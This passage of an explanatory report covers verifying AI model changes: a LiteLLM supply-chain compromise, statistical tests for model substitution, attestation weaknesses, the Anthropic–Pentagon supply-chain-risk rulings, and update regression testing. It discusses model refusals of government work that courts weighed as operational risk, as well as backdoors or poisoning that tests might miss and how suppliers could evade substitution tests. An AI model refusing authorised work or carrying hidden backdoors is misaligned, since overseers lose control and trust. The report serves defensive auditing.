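|---|---|
| Limited set of people who can approve changes to the release process | blocked the attacker's change, until the attacker used the owner's token to switch the restriction off |
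| Approval of releases from one device in the office | not in force: the company had relaxed it that week, and any two engineers could release |
| Short-lived publishing credentials instead of stored passwords | did not help, because the attacker ran the genuine release process |
| Signed images | the process signed the malicious image |
| Fixed tags for numbered releases | earlier releases stayed clean, but "latest" moved to the malicious one |

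The restriction on approvals was the only one that stopped the attacker for a time, and it failed because one account could remove it. Jensen and Wang concede that the same token could have removed the device rule too. They think the attacker used separate identities to keep the logs looking normal. The company needed an owner's account that couldn't bypass the rules alone, or an alarm when anyone bypassed them. It also needed to cancel exposed keys consistently. LiteLLM held security certificates throughout.

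This time pinned dependencies could not protect users of the official image, because the attacker had built that image. A hospital that had pinned an earlier image by its hash would have been safe, but one that checked only the signature would have installed the malware. On 15 November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived certificates tied to the release process. With these certificates, the October release would probably still have had a valid signature, because the attacker had changed that process.

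Comparing the package with the public source code would have worked better. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that the package contained three files absent from the source code under the same version number. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that in March the official repository had contained no matching release at all. A program could check for either mismatch automatically before installing an update.

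Several security firms identified the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). But LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00 UTC, more than an hour after publication, and then had to wake the people who could delete the images. By then many copies were in use. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Wiz also saw the attacker testing stolen cloud keys within hours. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Ankura (2026) reports no established link between the October attack and the group behind the March one.

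### How long to wait before updating

Both malicious releases lasted hours at most, so a user who waited a few days before installing new releases would have avoided them. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese firm, holds new Python packages for three days before its customers can install them, and says none of those customers was harmed in October. Dholakia and Jaff had promised a similar waiting period for LiteLLM's own dependencies after March.

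Delaying an update is risky when it is a security fix. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents can use a published fix to find the flaw and build a working attack before users have upgraded. In the same month as the attack, LiteLLM announced a private store that gives selected customers the most serious fixes before the public gets them. This shortens those customers' exposure, but other users still learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers.

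Because the two risks call for different delays, the hospital could hold ordinary updates for a week and let a named person approve an urgent fix the same day, after comparing the package with its source. It should also pin to a version that still receives fixes. A pin that nobody revisits protects against a malicious update but leaves every flaw found since then unfixed. The hospital needs separate tests to check whether the new version is good enough for patients.

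### Comparing a model's outputs

Users of a hosted model have no file to hash, so they have to infer a change from the answers. But answers vary even when nothing has changed. Most systems choose each word partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero should make the output repeatable, but on shared servers it usually doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times at zero randomness and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 had one continuation and eight had another.

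He traced this to the way servers process several customers' requests together. The size of the group varies with demand and alters the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Occasionally this changes which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. With software that gave the same result for any group size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A single answer that differs from last month's is therefore no evidence of a change, and a test has to compare sets of answers.

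Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed one in *Model Equality Testing*, for users who pay a company to run an open-weight model and want to know whether it is really running those weights. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect several answers to each prompt.
2. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the company's service (the *endpoint*) and collect the same number of answers.
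3. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Average this count for pairs within the reference set, pairs within the endpoint's set, and pairs with one answer from each.
5. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is near zero if both sets come from the same model.
6. Repeat the calculation many times on two sets that both come from the reference, to see how large the result gets by chance. If the endpoint's figure is higher than 95% of these, conclude that the endpoint differs.

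An example at one position in the answer shows why step 5 works. If the reference writes "penicillin" 90% of the time and "amoxicillin" 10%, while the endpoint writes them 80% and 20% of the time, two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two endpoint answers with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and one of each with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives 0.82 + 0.68 − 1.48 = 0.02. This equals the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, 0.1² + 0.1², so it is zero only when they are the same.

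With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test caught the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included compressed weights, further training and hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the published weights. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag one or two of 31 unaltered endpoints by chance. Compressing the weights to save memory would be enough to cause a difference, so the result doesn't show that the 11 were worse or that anyone meant to deceive.

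The hospital can't use the test in this form for its four tools, because it has no reference weights for a closed model. It can instead store a tool's answers on the day it approves the tool and compare later answers with them. If it sent 25 invented messages ten times each every week, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, and a 1% rate would produce about one every two years. A real alarm would be enough reason to call the vendor, though it wouldn't show whether the weights, a filter or the vendor's instructions had changed.

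Small or partial changes are much harder to detect. If an endpoint sends a share *f* of its requests to another model, every difference in probability is multiplied by *f*, and the test's result by *f*². At 10%, the result is a hundredth of what it would be if all requests went to the other model, so the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. The 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first would have been practically undetectable with this test.

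Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several such methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and concluded that a dishonest supplier could evade tests based on text alone, for example by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Tests that use the model's probabilities for each token need far fewer answers, but some suppliers don't disclose these probabilities, and variation between servers makes the results less clear.

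*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks its average probability. The test could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. In *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the supplier shares the random numbers it used so that a trusted copy of the model can repeat each choice. This method could reliably tell a model compressed to four bits from the original within 300 tokens. It requires the supplier's cooperation, and it suits open-weight models best because someone other than the supplier must hold the weights.

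Substitution is more common among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines 17 unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models and that 187 academic papers had relied on. In 45.83% of the paper's identity tests, the service failed to match the model it claimed to sell. If one of the hospital's vendors bought access from such a reseller, the dated version name would be little evidence of which model the vendor was using.

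### Hardware attestation

The protected hardware that some projects use to record training can also show a customer which model is answering. It isolates the part of the machine that handles the model and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter it. The processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs a statement containing the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The statement must also include a new random number sent by the customer's program, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The program then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects.

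The statement covers the weights only if the measured software hashes them as it loads them and adds the hash to the statement. The supplier could then keep the weights secret and still let the hospital check that today's hash matches last month's. The statement covers filters and instructions only if they are inside the sealed part. The connection also has to end inside the sealed part, or a dishonest supplier could show the hospital a statement from one machine and answer from another.

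Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of the AI features on its phones, lets a phone check a server's software before sending it data. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in a public log, and a phone sends data only to servers whose software matches a hash in the log. Protection of this kind can slow a model only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that typical requests to a language model slowed by less than 7% when Nvidia's H100 chip ran in its confidential computing mode.

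The protection is weaker against somebody who can open the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues put a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's encryption gives the same output whenever the same data is stored at the same address, so the researchers could work out secrets by watching the traffic, including the keys that sign attestations. With those keys they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. They also extended the attack to Nvidia's protected graphics chips. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what their products defend against.

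The chips' own software can also have flaws. In early 2025 Google researchers disclosed that AMD had checked updates to its processors' internal code with a key printed as an example in a public standard, so an administrator could install altered code. AMD released a fix. A signed statement includes the version of this internal code, and the hospital's program should reject old versions.

Most of the changes in this section were mistakes, and attestation would work well for detecting those that altered the software or the weights. It would not have detected the misrouting at Anthropic unless the long-text servers ran different measured software. It protects less against a supplier that owns the machines and is willing to cheat, because the supplier can then attach the device without anyone else's help. If the model runs on a separate cloud firm's machines, the supplier and the cloud firm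 would have to collude.

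## The dispute over Anthropic's power to alter Claude in military systems

The supplier of a hosted model can usually change it without asking anyone. In 2026 two US courts considered how far Anthropic could do this to Claude in military systems, and whether a company is a security risk because it can alter its own model. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, the government had previously reserved that label for foreign firms such as Huawei.

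### Two limits on use

Most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) was undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

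Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

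On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

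The paperwork followed. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### Two definitions of risk

There were two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two statutes. In 2010, Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern that a global computer industry left military networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That section, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, gives those powers to the head of any executive agency.

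| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | an "adversary" | a person |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the agency must do first | consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | get a joint recommendation from its heads of purchasing and IT, and give notice, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
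| Where Anthropic sued | a federal trial court in California | the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Section 3252 requires the government to be concerned about an adversary, while section 4713 covers risks from anyone. The case under section 4713 depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word requires malice because it ends a list of hostile acts. Read by itself, it could cover any deliberate change to a product, including a restriction the maker adds for safety.

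Neither statute supports Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government's lawyers conceded in California that the ban had no legal basis.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract, made the technical case for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

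These would be reasonable worries about the hosted model behind the hospital group's four tools. The California court found that Claude Gov worked differently:

- Anthropic only provided the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Once the model was in use, the company could not reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed.
- The deployed model was static. Anthropic could not patch it like ordinary software. It had to train a new model, which then replaced the old one completely.
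- Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, and only answered questions and requests.
- A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can step in.

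The Pentagon therefore controlled updates to Claude Gov, much as the hospital group controls updates to its summariser. The two limits on use existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

This account comes from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work, so it is supplier assurance. It is still better evidence than a vendor's answers to a questionnaire, because the other side ran the systems in question, had a strong reason to prove Anthropic wrong, and offered no evidence against the account. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions and did not claim to have found any.

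The government's case changed as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer government lawyers were arguing that the Pentagon was worried Anthropic might secretly poison a future model before delivering it, and that access to deployed models was not its "true concern".

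### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She read the statute as meant for covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government could give no concrete reason to expect sabotage. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and other AI vendors. Lin noted that many defence IT vendors could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. She held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms.

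The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael. Anthropic saw the assessment only after it had sued. Lin thought Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding about how its models work, and found that the government had violated the company's right to due process.

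Lin's most serious finding was that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She relied partly on timing, since Hegseth had announced the designation before anyone wrote the memo justifying it. Days earlier, he had suggested that Anthropic might be essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin found none of this consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

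Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and some claims concerning agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also said that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the court's order of 8 April, in which three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the order contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the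 military gets vital AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran).

On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions. It also took into account times when a Claude model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved these refusals.

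*Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story published by myMotherLode, reports that Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude that prevent some tasks. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas was concerned that a military operation could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

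The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It reasoned that the war made the matter urgent enough to excuse the lack of an earlier hearing. It also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of section 4713. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she did not think that a company could become a supply-chain risk through "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this contradicts the quotation and is probably a mistake.

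The two rulings are legally compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since section 4713, unlike the statute before her, does not require a bad motive. But the courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he wanted to punish a critic, while the majority found that he was responding to a failed negotiation. Neither court relied on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

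### The arguments on each side

The government's supporters are mainly concerned with who should be in charge. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk, whether or not it intends sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said in April that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

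Some people who do not side with the Pentagon share the concern about private power. The article in Tech Policy Press accepts that use restrictions are legal and common, but warns against "reverse regulation", in which companies settle basic questions of privacy and national security through their contracts. If that is the problem, a law on military AI would address it more directly than a ban on one supplier.

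The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Those who filed in support of Anthropic included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

Many of the legal critics think that the government has the right to stop using Anthropic but chose the wrong legal means. An analysis in Lawfare lists the ordinary options: ending contracts, declining to renew them, telling the main contractor on a given project not to use Anthropic, and, in an extreme case, formal debarment. The government replied in California that these would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin pointed to a rule against subcontracts of more than $45,000 with debarred companies. That rule exempts off-the-shelf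 products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the government's argument may have had some merit, but Michael's memo never raised it.

Just Security describes section 3252 as a narrow power to protect the most sensitive military systems, and says that using it in an ideological dispute over contract terms is an abuse. Another Lawfare article accepts that, from the government's perspective, Claude raises worrying questions about a vendor's reliability, but concludes that the designation went beyond the statute.

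The main objection to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning is that it could apply to almost anyone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider for threatening to cut off a customer that didn't pay. The majority could answer that it reviewed one decision, made in wartime after a real dispute, but its reading of "manipulate" doesn't depend on the war or the dispute.

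### What the Pentagon's tests could settle

Lin relied a good deal on the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run on each model. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability, and she treated that question as settled for the models in use. Research on backdoors gives more reason to doubt the tests. Prompts that imitate planned tasks can show that a model refuses legitimate military work or does it badly, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger only the maker knows. If Anthropic poisoned a future version of Claude, the tests might well miss it.

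The same is true of every other company that could supply the Pentagon with a model, as the government's "black box" concession implies. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model reduces the danger only if the competitor is less likely to cheat, and the tests can't show that either. The Pentagon would be relying on its judgement of the people involved. That is a normal basis for choosing a supplier, but the courts disagreed about whether it can also justify excluding a supplier from other companies' military work.

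The majority also fears that the model might refuse at a bad moment, which could happen without a secret or an update. A model that has learned to avoid certain tasks might refuse an order that resembles one of them, in a situation that no tester thought of. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This seems the more realistic of the government's two concerns, though again it applies to any language model trained to refuse some requests.

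The record contains little evidence that Anthropic had interfered with the military's use of Claude. The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

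The courts also gave different weight to update control. Lin reasoned that a threat from future versions could not be urgent because the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into service, which left time to tell Anthropic about the concern and hear its reply. The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic would make those versions. This view has some merit, since a right to reject updates protects a customer less if it can't tell good updates from bad ones and would fall behind by rejecting them all. But the customer keeps a working copy that it has already tested and that the supplier can't access, which the hospital group lacks for the model behind its four tools. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can still be a supply-chain risk after giving up all access to its deployed models.

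### The removal order and the rehearing request

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also applied to contracts with defence companies. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the government was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. If Michael's memo had been right about the company's power to disable the model, keeping it for half a year during a war would have been reckless. With a static model, the delay would make sense even if the maker were hostile, because the existing copy would keep working as before. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

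The order was in effect for three weeks before Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March blocked the section 3252 designation and the accompanying measures. The government then directed contractors to reinstate Anthropic's services, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now*. The injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation.

Within three weeks, the designation had effects outside the military. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about it. Trade associations told the court that their members had to rework products containing output from Claude, without clear guidance on what the rules required.

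Since the September ruling, contractors have had to consider section 4713 again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that those whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to identify and report any direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in government work, and stop that use if the Pentagon tells them to. A contractor can comply only if its software vendors disclose which models they use.

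On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the novelty of the issues. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can still use Claude because Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

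## How a change is checked independently before use

The Pentagon could refuse a new version of Claude Gov, and the hospital group can also refuse any new version of the model behind its summariser. To use that right well, the group has to check each version before patients depend on it.

### From notice to release

A supplier's notice is useful only if the hospital knows which of its tools are affected, and the Health Sector Council warns that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated vendor lists. In the notice, the supplier should identify the exact version and say whether the change is to the weights, the filters, the standing instructions, a library or the hardware. It should give the date the old version stops working and its own test results, including those that got worse. It should also say whether the change fixes a security flaw, because that affects how long the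 hospital can safely wait. The vendors can promise all this in their contracts, but for the summariser, staff have to rely on whatever the producer publishes.

A vendor may also test a new version on some customers before announcing it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes how AI companies give randomly selected users answers from an updated model to compare it with the current one. The hospital should have its vendors leave it out of these tests. Otherwise a patient could get a letter drafted by a version that nobody at the hospital has tested.

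Next the hospital decides how much testing the change needs. CERRE suggests that regulators distinguish changes to the model itself, to the system around it, to its safeguards and to human oversight. It also cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This is sensible for a machine with a new door handle. But when a model gets new weights, nobody can tell in advance which of its abilities are unaffected, so the hospital has to repeat every test. It could use four classes:

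| Class | Example | Tests to repeat | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | a new library version, same weights | compare old and new outputs on the fixed notes | the summariser's technical manager |
| Significant | new weights, compression or standing instructions | all clinical tests | a named clinician |
| New use | summaries go to patients as well as staff | all tests, plus new ones for that use | the committee that approves new tools |
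| Emergency | a fix for a flaw that attackers are using | a short set overnight, the rest afterwards | a named person on call |

The tester should be independent of both the model's producer and the team that wants the update. A university department could hold the test notes, run both versions and have clinicians mark the summaries without knowing which version wrote them. It should set the pass mark before seeing any results, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects of medical device makers that plan changes in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse a narrow failure.

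The clinician who can refuse the update shouldn't report to the manager of the summariser project. A refusal is final for the summariser, but for the four tools that call a hosted model, it lasts only until the supplier retires the old version.

A version that passes can then be introduced in stages. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, the FDA is considering several ways to show that a device's test results carry over to real care: reviewing its responses to past patient information, running it without letting the output affect care, having clinicians review it, or conducting a clinical study. The hospital could use the second method by having the new version summarise each day's notes for two weeks while doctors see only the old version's summaries. After that, one ward would start using the new version.

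The hospital should also decide in advance when to return to the old version. Suppose the ward produces 200 notes a day, a clinician checks every summary, and 5% of the old version's summaries, or ten a day, are faulty. If the rule is to go back after any day with 20 or more faulty summaries, a new version that is no worse would trigger the rule by chance about once a year. A new version with twice the error rate would trigger it within three days about nine times out of ten. If the new version omits a serious allergy that the old one would have included, the ward should stop using it that day, whatever the count.

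### Updates that are better on average

Suppliers usually promote an update with average scores, which can hide "negative flips", questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates within families of open-weight models. The updates raised accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points on average across the tasks, but on a set of 500 short programming tasks, each new version failed between 17 and 40 that the old one had solved. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

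The hospital can't safely save work by testing only the cases that the old version found difficult, because an update can break easy ones too. In multiple-choice questions, the cases that broke tended to be ones on which the old version had been unsure. This was much less true in mathematics and programming, and on one set of programming tasks the old version's confidence was hardly better than guessing at predicting which cases would break. The test notes should therefore be a random sample that includes plenty of easy ones.

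Sheng and Lu also tried keeping both versions and sending the riskiest-looking 10% of cases to the old one. This repaired some flips but lost some answers that only the new version got right. One of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. The hospital could do this with its summariser, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it could then skip testing.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports larger losses. The study had models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. It kept the instructions the same and changed only the model. The accuracy figures below are averages of its two test sets.

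| Update | Correct before | Correct after | Went from right to wrong, as a share of all grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59% | 46% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the grades that the old model got right, but this can't be right given their accuracy figures. Accuracy fell by about 21 points, and losing 28% of the correct grades could lower it by only 16. The figures fit if the percentage refers to all grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the grades its predecessor got right. Llama 3.1 was much more accurate than Llama 3 but still lost more than a quarter of the grades Llama 3 got right. Chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, at least for the Gemini models, whose accuracy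 hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test three times.

The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. When told to work through a fixed list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 Mini did better than GPT-4o Mini, scoring 45% against 39% on one of the test sets. An update can therefore improve one hospital's tool and make another's worse, even if both call the same model.

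The study covers grading search results, which is a different task from summarising medical notes, so the hospital may see smaller losses. But the study applies directly if the hospital uses a language model to mark its test summaries, because an update to the marking model can change the marks even when the summariser stays the same. The Coalition for Secure AI counts evaluation tools as part of the supply chain for similar reasons. The department should pin the marking model to one version and have clinicians check a sample of its marks.

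### Tests that the supplier has not seen

If a producer has the hospital's test notes, it can train the next version on them or adjust the instructions given to the model until the model handles those notes correctly. The score then no longer predicts how the model will handle other notes. This can happen without dishonesty, because a published test can end up in the next training dataset by accident.

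The hospital can easily keep its tests private for the summariser, which runs on the hospital's own machines. For a tool that calls a hosted model, every test note goes to the supplier. The hospital can still keep the correct answers to itself, use invented notes and have a contract that forbids the supplier from retaining the notes. It shouldn't give a vendor the exact notes that a new version failed, since the vendor could then fix only those, but it can describe the mistake and make up new examples.

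The test notes should also stay the same between versions. If the department used new notes each time, a better score might only mean the notes were easier. A fixed set goes out of date, though, as doctors start prescribing new drugs and the hospital changes its forms. The department could add a batch of recent notes every year, run both the approved version and the new one on them, and report results for the old and new batches separately.

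### How many notes a comparison needs

Suppose clinicians mark each summary as correct or incorrect. If the two versions are correct on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all notes, the number of notes needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The difference the department observes will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). If the department treats a difference as real only when it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, two equally good versions will cause a false alarm 5% of the time. To catch a real fall 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard deviations beyond that limit, or 2.8 from zero. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives the formula.

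Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% correct takes 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05², or about 430 notes per version. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.01², or about 8,200. If a clinician takes three minutes to mark each summary, marking both versions takes 43 hours in the first case and 820 in the second.

The department needs fewer notes if it gives both versions the same ones, because then it only has to look at those on which they differ. Suppose accuracy again falls from 95% to 94%, because the new version makes new errors on 2% of the notes and corrects old errors on 1%. A standard test for paired results then needs about 2,350 notes instead of 8,200. The reduction is smaller when the versions disagree more often, and the department won't know how often they disagree until it has run them.

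Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that an update is harmless. With 430 separate notes per version, the department would miss a one-point fall about nine times in ten. Five updates in a row could each lose a point and still pass, leaving the summariser at 90%. The department should compare each update with the version the hospital first approved as well as with the current one.

### Rare harms and frequent releases

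Some mistakes, such as omitting an allergy, are so serious that the hospital wants to see none. If the new version omits no allergies in 3,000 test notes, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital that summarises 2,000 notes a day could still have two omissions a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the department would need about 300,000 clean results.

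No clinician can mark that many summaries, but a program can check them for mistakes it is able to recognise, such as an allergy that is in the patient's record but missing from the summary. The department could run the new version on 150 days of old notes and have the program compare the summaries with the records. For a harm that takes judgement to spot, such as a summary that makes a worrying symptom sound trivial, the hospital has to accept a weaker guarantee and rely more on clinicians noticing it once the new version is in use.

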